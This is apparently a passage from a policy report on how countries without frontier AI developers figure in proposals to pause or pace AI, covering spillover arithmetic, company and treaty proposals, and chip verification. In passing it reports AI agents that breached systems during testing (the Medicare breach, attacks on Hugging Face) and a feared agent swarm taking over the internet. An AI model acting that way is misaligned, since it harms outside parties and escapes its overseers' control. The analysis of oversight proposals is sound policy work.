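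### The arithmetic of spillovers

A spillover is a harm or benefit of AI development that affects people outside the country where the development takes place. Spillovers can lead even a competent government to permit development that does more harm than good.

Suppose a country would gain B by allowing some risky AI development. The expected harm to the whole world is H, and 26% of it would fall at home, which is roughly the American share of the world economy. (If the harm fell equally on every person, the American share would be about 4%.) A government that counts only effects on its own country allows the development whenever B is greater than 0.26H. If we ignore benefits abroad, the world as a whole gains only when B is greater than H.

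If the total harm H is $100 billion and the developer country's benefit B is $40 billion, that country suffers $26 billion of the harm and comes out $14 billion ahead. Its government therefore proceeds, even though everyone else loses $74 billion and the world as a whole is $60 billion worse off.

What changes when the harmed countries have a say depends on what kind of say it is. If they could make the developer country pay for all the harm it caused abroad, it would bear the full $100 billion and stop. If they had no such right, they could still offer to pay it to stop. It would accept anything above $14 billion, and they would be better off paying anything below $74 billion. But each of them would prefer that the others paid, which is a common reason for such deals to fail. (The payment needn't be money. Electricity or sites for data centres might do.)

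The countries could also decide jointly, counting the harm to all members of the group. The group wouldn't need to include the whole world. Because the project is worth 40% of the total harm, the group would reject it if the developer country's partners bore just over another 14% of that harm. Two big powers that together bear 43% of the harm would also reject this project if they decided jointly. But they would approve a project that brought them $50 billion, even though it would cost the rest of the world $57 billion. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore be better than a decision by either alone, but it would still permit some development that other countries have good reason to oppose.

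Giving every country a veto would go too far. If B were $120 billion, the project would be worth having, and the developer country could compensate everybody and keep $20 billion. But a country facing $1 billion of harm could still use its veto to demand most of that $20 billion.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Benefits cross borders too. In October, researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Australia had to take several government sites down, but it could repair them before attackers found the same flaws.

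A selfish government goes ahead when its country's share of the benefit is greater than its share of the harm. If both shares are 26% of the world total, this happens exactly when the total benefit is greater than the total harm, so the government makes the right decision for the world without consulting anyone. The spillover argument for a pause therefore depends on harm spreading more widely than benefits. This is plausible, because profits, tax revenue and military advantage mostly stay in the developer country, but it's an empirical claim and hard to measure.

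The developer country can also be too cautious. Suppose the harm is still $100 billion, but the developer country gains only $20 billion and the rest of the world gains $90 billion. The developer country would decline to go ahead because it would lose a net $6 billion, even though the world as a whole would gain a net $10 billion. Middle powers would then have an interest in preventing a pause.

The example also assumes that a government weighs the costs. In the Medicare case, if anyone weighed them, it was OpenAI, and a company can ignore harm to people in its own country as well as to foreigners. OpenAI suffered some embarrassment and had to apologise, but it paid no fine, so its share of the harm was far below 26%.

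Human extinction is different because a state would lose all its own citizens, however many people died elsewhere. If a government values the lives of its 340 million citizens at $10 million each, a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion, or about a year of American output. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would need an enormous benefit to accept that risk. If it goes ahead, it presumably thinks the chance is much smaller, or that a rival will build the same thing anyway. Making it count foreign deaths would increase the expected loss, but wouldn't settle whether either belief is right. The spillover argument is therefore most useful for disasters that countries would survive, such as large cyberattacks.

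### Harm from testing and harm from use

The Australian Signals Directorate's annual report lists "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" as a new threat, separate from the deliberate use of AI by criminals and foreign governments. The distinction matters for a pause because a country can regulate some of these harms by itself.

| Source of harm | Example | What the affected country's law can do | What a pause on more capable models would do |
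|---|---|---|---|
| Development and testing abroad | The Medicare breach | Demand reports, and punish companies it can reach | Reduce the testing of new models, but not of existing ones |
| Use at home | A local firm's AI agent leaks customer records | License, restrict or ban the product | Little about products already on sale |
| Use abroad | Foreign hackers attack a hospital | Little, beyond making the hospital protect itself | Slow the improvement of the hackers' tools |

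National law works best on AI used at home, and a government mainly worried about chatbots in schools or agents in banks can act without a pause. Use abroad is much harder to control. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that most governments had no access to Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the company said could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Those governments run the same software as everyone else, so they face the risk without having the tool. The article also cites malicious code that spread to over 200,000 computers worldwide in 2017 and accidentally disrupted hospitals across England.

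A pause that began years ago and limited models to the level of GPT-4 would probably have prevented the Medicare breach. A pause that froze capabilities at the level of June 2026 might not have, because OpenAI would still have had the agent and wanted to test it. Developers might even do more testing during a pause, since they are supposed to spend the time on safety work. Tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task, as Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times. A rule that kept unsafeguarded agents off the open internet would have been a less drastic remedy than a pause, but it would have had to bind OpenAI in California, where Australia can't inspect a laboratory without permission.

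## Proposals addressed to AI companies and their home governments, 2023 to 2026

Most people who want to slow frontier AI have appealed to the companies and the American government, which could do it directly. These appeals seldom mention Australia or other countries without frontier developers. The omission is not usually deliberate, and some of the texts are vague enough to allow a middle power a role.

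### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not say which governments, but the limit would have held back only one or two developers at the time, so in practice they were asking the US government.

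The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" states that decisions about advanced AI systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. That principle applies to Australians as much as to Americans. But the letter includes no procedure for anyone else to make those decisions, and its main request is addressed to the tech leaders themselves.

More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a pause, but the laboratories ignored it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. No government imposed a moratorium either. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" (reprinted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the statement,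 perhaps because it included no specific demands.

### Who would lift the ban proposed in 2025

Unlike a six-month pause, the ban on superintelligence in the institute's October 2025 statement has no fixed end date. It would last until there was scientific consensus and public buy-in, but the signatories don't say who would judge when those conditions had been met. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders.

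A scientific consensus would presumably include scientists in middle powers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known signatories, work in Montreal and Toronto. This would give a voice to Canadian researchers but not to the Canadian government. The researchers would also struggle to judge whether a particular system was safe if an American company held the evidence and they had no right to see it.

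"Public buy-in" is harder to define. If it required only a majority of Americans, about 2% of the world's population could lift the ban for everyone. If every country had to agree, opposition from one country's public could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A worldwide majority would fall between the two, but nobody knows how to measure one, and many governments would not accept the result. Still, of the main proposals from 2023 to 2026, only this one might give people in a country without a developer some right to refuse. A middle power that supported it would do well to ask for a definition of "public buy-in".

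### OpenAI's international organisation

The companies have also made proposals. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body for the most advanced AI in *Governance of superintelligence*. They returned to the idea in May 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States could use its lead to build a global body in which countries around the world, including China, might take part, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

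In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, call for an international organisation to "coordinate leading AI efforts". One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar statement a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

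Altman and Pachocki don't say which countries would belong to the organisation, how they would vote or who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. They want many countries to "build, benefit, and hold power", but that passage is about AI in general. An organisation that coordinates leading AI efforts could easily include only the countries that have such efforts.

Soon afterwards, in the Financial Times, Altman named the International Atomic Energy Agency, global aviation rules and international financial standards as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These would give middle powers very different amounts of influence. Many states without nuclear weapons sit on the atomic agency's 35-country board. Almost every country belongs to the UN's aviation body, including those that have never built an airliner. The main banking standards, however, come from a committee in Basel with members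 from 28 jurisdictions, and many countries with no vote on the committee adopt them too. Altman wants the United States to lead the new framework, according to *Sam Altman Pushes for US-Led Global AI Watchdog*, so something like the Basel committee is perhaps more likely.

OpenAI came closest to acknowledging other countries' stake in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that a failure of one of the most advanced models could also harm people in other countries. He wants compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. But he concludes that the United States needs credible standards at home so that it can lead abroad, and he hopes to persuade American lawmakers in Congress and the states.

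Lehane also wants the law to require "prompt written notice" to any organisation whose security a model has broken during testing. He published the proposal on 9 September, within about a day of OpenAI's late email to Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. The statement asks the American government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown yet, but the signatories want the option because the pressure on each company and country is too great for any of them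 to slow down alone.

Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. An early count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore good evidence of what the companies were prepared to support, but weaker evidence of pressure from their own staff.

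The statement contains nothing about who would take part in the international effort. One signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, commented that "as a foreign national" he saw an American-supported effort as existential. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought participation by the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and that other countries "would obviously be swayed" by their commitment.

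This is the easiest of the 2026 proposals for a middle power to join, because the immediate task is research. Leicht and Singer point out that verification science is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Canada or Japan could pay for some of that work without US permission, but they would need the companies' cooperation to test the results on frontier systems.

### Amodei's three steps

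In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

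Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company, such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, but he gave foreign governments no part in choosing the evaluators or receiving their reports. A country like Australia could demand the reports from companies that sell there, but it would face the same difficulties that its planned law already faces.

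Nearly all the companies that would then agree on standards and limits are American, and they might need their government to waive competition law. An American waiver might not be enough, because EU competition law can apply to agreements made abroad if they affect the European market. A middle power might therefore have more influence here than Amodei's outline suggests. The European Commission could ask to see the terms in return for its approval, though it would be awkward for the Commission to seem to be blocking a safety measure.

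Governments without a frontier developer are first mentioned, though not by name, in the last step, in which "the US and other democratic governments" try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *The problem with slowing down AI* in The Times of Israel, Amodei lists four possible agreements in order of difficulty, but he doesn't say what other countries would do under each.

| Possible agreement | Amodei's view of its difficulty | What a country with no frontier developer could do |
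|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons | Most feasible | Sign, and enforce the ban at home |
| Test models before release, possibly through a global standards body | More difficult | Join the body and supply testers |
| Set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | Harder still | Help with checking, since it has no such work of its own to slow |
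| Limit the overall rate of development, or pause it | Most difficult | Help with checking, and refuse to host work that has moved abroad |

A country without a developer could do the most under the ban on dangerous uses, because a terrorist can misuse a model anywhere. Under a pause, it would have little AI development of its own to restrict, so its usefulness would depend on whether it could inspect data centres or keep out work displaced from other countries. Leicht's point that such countries could become havens for this work weakens Ball's assumption that they would simply follow.

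Amodei's November summary of the plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), differs slightly from the earlier version. Democratic governments and industry first govern the pace together, and the United States then seeks coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The summary includes other democracies earlier but no longer mentions them in the talks with Beijing. That omission may not mean much in a one-sentence summary, but it leaves unclear whether countries such as Japan or Canada would take part in those talks.

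### The case for starting with a few companies

The best argument for addressing proposals to AI companies and their home governments is speed. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, a treaty with dozens of parties would come too late, and even national legislation might. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers worked on legislation because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

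In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also asked the companies to coordinate a slower pace themselves. They thought such initiatives were probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their hope in voluntary action is striking, since they had just passed laws on frontier AI.

The small number of frontier developers also helps. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier, so a deal between them would cover much of the most advanced work. The American government can also act quickly. Besides suspending Anthropic's models in June, it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it, according to Fortune (2026). But Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused to join, almost as much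 risk would remain.

An embedded evaluator would also see unreleased models, internal messages and training methods, and learning about any of these could save a competitor a lot of time and money. A company can hold a small team of evaluators to a contract more easily than it can hold inspectors from thirty governments, some of which have AI companies of their own. This is a good reason to limit who sees the material, but the evaluators could still share their conclusions more widely. They could tell the Australian or Japanese government that a company had missed a safety commitment without explaining how it trains its models.

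### The objection that the companies would write their own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse. He doesn't think the solution can come from the company that is winning the competition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay, and Karpf notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. (OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety.)

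Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Nobody has given METR that power. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar criticism, calling the arrangement "company-controlled" until the companies settle the details and make them public.

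Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on behalf of those outside the United States. Under Amodei's plan, he wrote, a few powerful laboratories "based in one country" would agree on the standards and how fast AI should advance. He thought a small group with shared commercial interests should not write such rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has commercial interests too, since these laboratories compete with Cohere and could write standards that suit large companies. His objection isn't simply self-serving, though, because a limit that slowed only the leaders would help Cohere catch up.

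Amodei's own text supports the objection. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Anthropic had earlier written that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. A slowdown is easier for the leader to accept if it preserves the current ranking. The June suspension showed that an ally doesn't automatically share in an American lead. A middle power might prefer a slowdown that let others catch up, or that guaranteed access to the models in return for support.

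The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about who writes the rules is similar to Gomez's.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and wants to replace those rules with democratically accountable standards. In his plan, the standards would be accountable mainly to American voters. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) makes a more radical proposal for a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. If its membership matched the world's population, about 40 of every 1,000 members would be American. The assembly would have a strong claim to speak for the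 people affected, but it would depend on governments to carry out its decisions.

### What the companies have done since

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leicht said the president might use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating.

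On 29 September, however, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems
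- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give a committee of its board responsibility for overseeing all this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no legal force. The accord covers much of Amodei's first step and a little of his second. The reported commitments do not limit the rate of progress or require the companies to tell foreign governments anything. If one of these companies' agents broke into another Australian website, the accord would probably make the company more likely to notice, but whether Australia heard about it would still depend on the company or some other law.

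By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's second essay outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some form of pacing. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In response, thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, that this encourages others to race, and that the example isn't good enough to justify it.

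The two home governments have also made some progress on the last step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Amir had suggested that middle powers could draft a crisis line because rivals would never propose one to each other, but Washington and Beijing seem to have managed this without their help.

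## A treaty led by the United States and China: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific than Amodei about the part other countries would play. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on each. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

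The halt could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but developers could make only small changes to them.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) calls the text a sample treaty, meant to show that a halt is possible. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign it and that their numbers are guesses, so it would be unfair to treat every gap as deliberate. But an earlier version of the treaty had very different rules, which shows that they did think about who should vote.

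### Who makes the decisions

The countries that join form a coalition with two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and updates the technical rules. The Executive Council sits above it and "initially consists of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China".

The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the technical body's director-general and approves short-notice inspections. It acts only by consensus, so either country can block a decision, and either can veto what the technical body does. No other member has a vote on the Council's decisions or the technical body's actions. In an emergency the director-general can tighten the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

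Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but they give no procedure for admitting them. A change to the governance structure counts as an amendment, which takes effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council", so the United States and China would presumably both have to agree to each addition. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a Council made up "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries. The Council can also invite selected members to join its discussions without a vote, and can show them sensitive information.

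The draft keeps the Council small for two reasons. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement works without them. And the fewer governments have to approve a change, the faster the coalition can respond to new research.

Some arithmetic supports the point about speed. If each Council member has a 90% chance of accepting a given change, independently of the others, two members will both accept it 81% of the time, but fifteen will all accept it only about 21% of the time. This is an argument against requiring unanimity in a large council, though, because fifteen members deciding by majority would pass the same change almost every time.

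### What an ordinary member owes and receives

A country that joins without a Council seat takes on a long list of duties.

- It must prevent any work on its territory that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. It must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against such work in countries outside the agreement.
- Within 120 days it must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites, which inspectors then monitor. It must send the technical body a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days.
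- It must report any planned training run above 10^22 FLOP, with the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors have to approve the run in writing, on site.
- It must set up or empower an agency to enforce a ban on certain research, such as better ways of training general-purpose models. High-risk organisations may have to accept resident American and Chinese auditors.
- It may not sell advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the coalition without authorisation.
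- It must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

In return, the member can keep using AI chips and existing models under supervision. When it buys chips from another member, there is a "presumption of approval". It pays nothing towards the coalition's regular budget, which the Council members fund, but it pays for its own agency and inspections. For a country with no frontier developer, the main benefit is probably inspectors' assurance that the United States and China have stopped too.

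Other benefits are less certain. The paper mentions security as a possible inducement, but no article commits anyone to defend a member. MIRI has separately suggested giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work and having rich members share poor members' costs, but the draft doesn't require either.

The United States would give up more than most signatories. The authors acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A country without a frontier developer would mainly give up the option of having one and some control over its own computers.

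### One country's first years as a member

A hypothetical country of 15 million people has three commercial data centres and a dozen university clusters. After it signs the treaty, its officials spend four months finding and registering chips. The universities complain because the threshold of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded laboratory owns. Some of their chips have to move to a shared site, where researchers can still use them remotely.

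In the second year, the country's hospitals want to train a diagnostic model with 5×10^22 FLOP, which takes about 14 hours on 1,000 H100s. They hand over the code, give the technical body access to the patient data and wait for an American and a Chinese inspector. Either inspector can refuse approval, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal.

The government can help by asking the technical body to exempt medical models. The draft allows such exemptions, but either Council member can veto them. Like every member, the government also has a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict. An ordinary member can best influence the rules there, although the same vetoes apply.

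The country then suspects that a company in a neighbouring member state is hiding chips. It notifies its neighbour, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The explanation is poor, so the country asks the Council for a challenge inspection. If the United States and China both agree, inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and the complaining country can reject any inspector it doesn't trust. But either power may block the inspection if the neighbour is its close ally.

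Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, whereas their draft allows one only if every member of the Council votes for it.

The country would have even less chance if the suspicious data centre were in Virginia. The United States would vote on whether to inspect itself, because the draft doesn't require Council members to stand aside from their own cases. China could investigate independently, using what the technical body collects. That body must pass everything to both powers unfiltered but has no such duty to anyone else, so the country would have to hope that China took up its complaint.

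Suppose the United States accuses the country of allowing a prohibited training run. The accused government can respond and has a say over which inspectors come, but it has no vote on whether it broke the rules and no court to appeal to. If the Council finds against it, the penalties include sanctions and giving up hardware. A friendly Council member could block such a finding, so Japan or Pakistan would be safer than a country close to neither the United States nor China.

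A member can leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. During that time, it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or disable them permanently. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still use force against it.

### Sanctions and force against non-parties

A country that refuses to join would lose most of its access to hardware. Article I allows only members to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Members would normally refuse to sell the country AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell it even the advanced chips used in phones. It could still rent computing power in a member's data centres, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could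 end that too.

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council.

If these fail, the member may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military action. It must limit harm to civilians, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. It must also publish what it is attacking and the conditions under which it would stop. The Council reviews each action, but the member doesn't need its approval beforehand.

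A system far short of superintelligence could trigger this article. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. A country that had not joined the treaty would therefore be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence if it trained a similar model for its own language.

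Members also promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. This seems to apply even to a member whose data centre another member has bombed.

The legal basis is doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run isn't one. A treaty also can't normally impose duties on a state that hasn't joined it. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. These are good evidence that states carry out such attacks, but much weaker evidence that the attacks are lawful.

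The proposal to use force is older than the draft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for TIME in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large AI clusters, including military ones, and to agree immediately to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs.

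Yudkowsky did not describe a body that would examine the evidence before an attack or review the decision afterwards. Scher and colleagues keep the airstrike but add conditions. They note that similar agreements usually leave such threats unspoken, but they prefer to be explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and written rules can limit abuse. A government that stayed out would at least know what the coalition might attack and how to end the attacks.

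### Whether the work would move abroad

MIRI shares Leicht's worry that a single country outside a pause could become a haven. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

In November 2025, MIRI published a longer answer, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* It concedes that only a worldwide pause could remove the risk entirely. Researchers might emigrate to a country outside the agreement, members might secretly move projects there, and companies there could undercut competitors bound by the rules. MIRI expects small countries to be the most hesitant to join, because monitoring would be expensive relative to the size of their economies.

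The draft would reward countries for joining and penalize them for staying out. Members would refuse to sell chips to non-parties and would ban imports of their AI services. A non-party's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The research ban would apply abroad, so an engineer from a member state who moved to a non-party to continue prohibited work would risk arrest. If these measures failed, members would use sabotage and force.

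The answer is persuasive about hardware, at least while so few companies can make the best chips, but less so about software. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in about four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week, at a site too small for inspectors to monitor. The title of a December 2025 post on MIRI's blog suggests that the rate for catching up with existing models "might actually be 60×" a year, which would shorten the four years to just over one. MIRI replies that the research ban would slow this progress, and that a country with few chips would need many years to make the same progress alone.

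### Two drafts with more room for other countries

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but has almost the opposite rules for membership. Any state could join, and the treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. New Zealand and Chile, for example, could bring it into force by themselves, although it would not then stop any frontier developer.

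The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They would also negotiate to create an agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti includes a promise to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI around the world, and does not authorize anyone to use force. But his treaty would restrict ordinary members more in one respect, because it bans using models above the limit as well as developing them. Hospitals and offices would lose GPT-4 and most of its successors.

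MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It gives every member one vote in an annual conference, which elects ten members of a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. Eight council votes would be enough to order an inspection of an American data centre, even if the United States objected.

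| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets general policy | A conference of all parties, with no voting rule | A conference of all parties, with one vote each | The United States and China |
| Who can order an inspection | Left to later negotiation | A majority of the 15-seat council | The United States and China, if both agree |
| How the main text changes | No amendment procedure | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days | The Council must agree unanimously |
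| Who pays for the central body | Left to later negotiation | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members |
| Force against outsiders | No provision | Any party may use it as a last resort | Any party may use it as a last resort |

The United States and China are much more likely to sign the later draft, because neither would want ten rotating members to be able to send inspectors into its military data centres. But MIRI could have proposed an intermediate design, such as one in which the two powers kept their vetoes over the training limits while all members voted on whether to add new duties for ordinary members.

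### The case for a treaty without a vote

A week after publishing the draft, MIRI defended its general approach in *The Coalition* (2025) by comparing it to a military alliance against a common enemy, such as the alliance of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Rivals work together in such an alliance because the threat is worse than their quarrel. MIRI considers nuclear non-proliferation a weaker comparison, because non-proliferation aims to keep dangerous technology away from the wrong people, whereas this agreement would also stop the superpowers from developing it.

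MIRI's draft sets the same limit on training for China as for smaller states such as Chile, which answers part of the complaint about fairness. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five states keep weapons that the others renounce.

Wartime alliances offer less reassurance to countries that stay out. Britain occupied neutral Iceland in 1940, and a year later Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran. The comparison also depends on governments agreeing that there is an enemy, and MIRI concedes the possible objection that superintelligence isn't a clear or external threat. A government that doubted the danger would see two rival powers claiming the right to bomb its data centres.

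The essay also praises the wartime Allies for planning the peace at the Bretton Woods conference on the world's financial system before they had won the war. Forty-four countries sent delegations. The nearest equivalent in the draft is a review conference every three years, which all members may attend but at which only the Council can change the agreement.

Scher and colleagues respond to the complaint about votes by saying that their draft reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities". They accept that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if joining serves their interests, and they leave the Council's final membership open so that governments can negotiate over seats. They expect most countries to sign willingly once they understand the risk, and they propose sanctions against some of the rest.

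The reply is strongest when one compares the treaty with the present situation. Australia now has no vote on what OpenAI trains or tests, and the treaty would at least require OpenAI to stop training more capable models. A government that believed in a 10% chance of human extinction, the figure the authors use, would be foolish to reject the treaty because an American inspector might delay its hospitals' software.

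But the need for speed doesn't explain all the powers that the draft gives the Council. Requiring members to stand aside from their own cases wouldn't slow it down, and neither would allowing appeals after an emergency had passed. The Council could also loosen the rules by granting exemptions for training above the limit, so the United States and China could approve a joint project of their own without asking anyone else. They would have a motive to do so whenever their potential gains outweighed their own share of the risk.

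An ordinary member's best chance to change these terms is before it signs. MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because of their place in the chip supply chain, yet neither has a seat on the Council. MIRI proposes that Taiwan accept the rules without being a party, as it does for nuclear inspections. The Dutch government could refuse to join until it had a seat or a right of appeal. After joining, it would have much less to bargain with, because ASML would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell a lithography machine, even to another member.

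## Chips and data centres: what verification needs from countries that build no frontier models

Whether the Dutch government could bargain for a seat on the Council depends on how much a pause would need its help. Checking compliance with a pause mostly means tracking AI chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. Inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory, find the ones already sold, enter the data centres that house them and work out what the chips are computing. Much of this work would happen in countries that build no frontier models.

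### Following chips from the factory to the buyer

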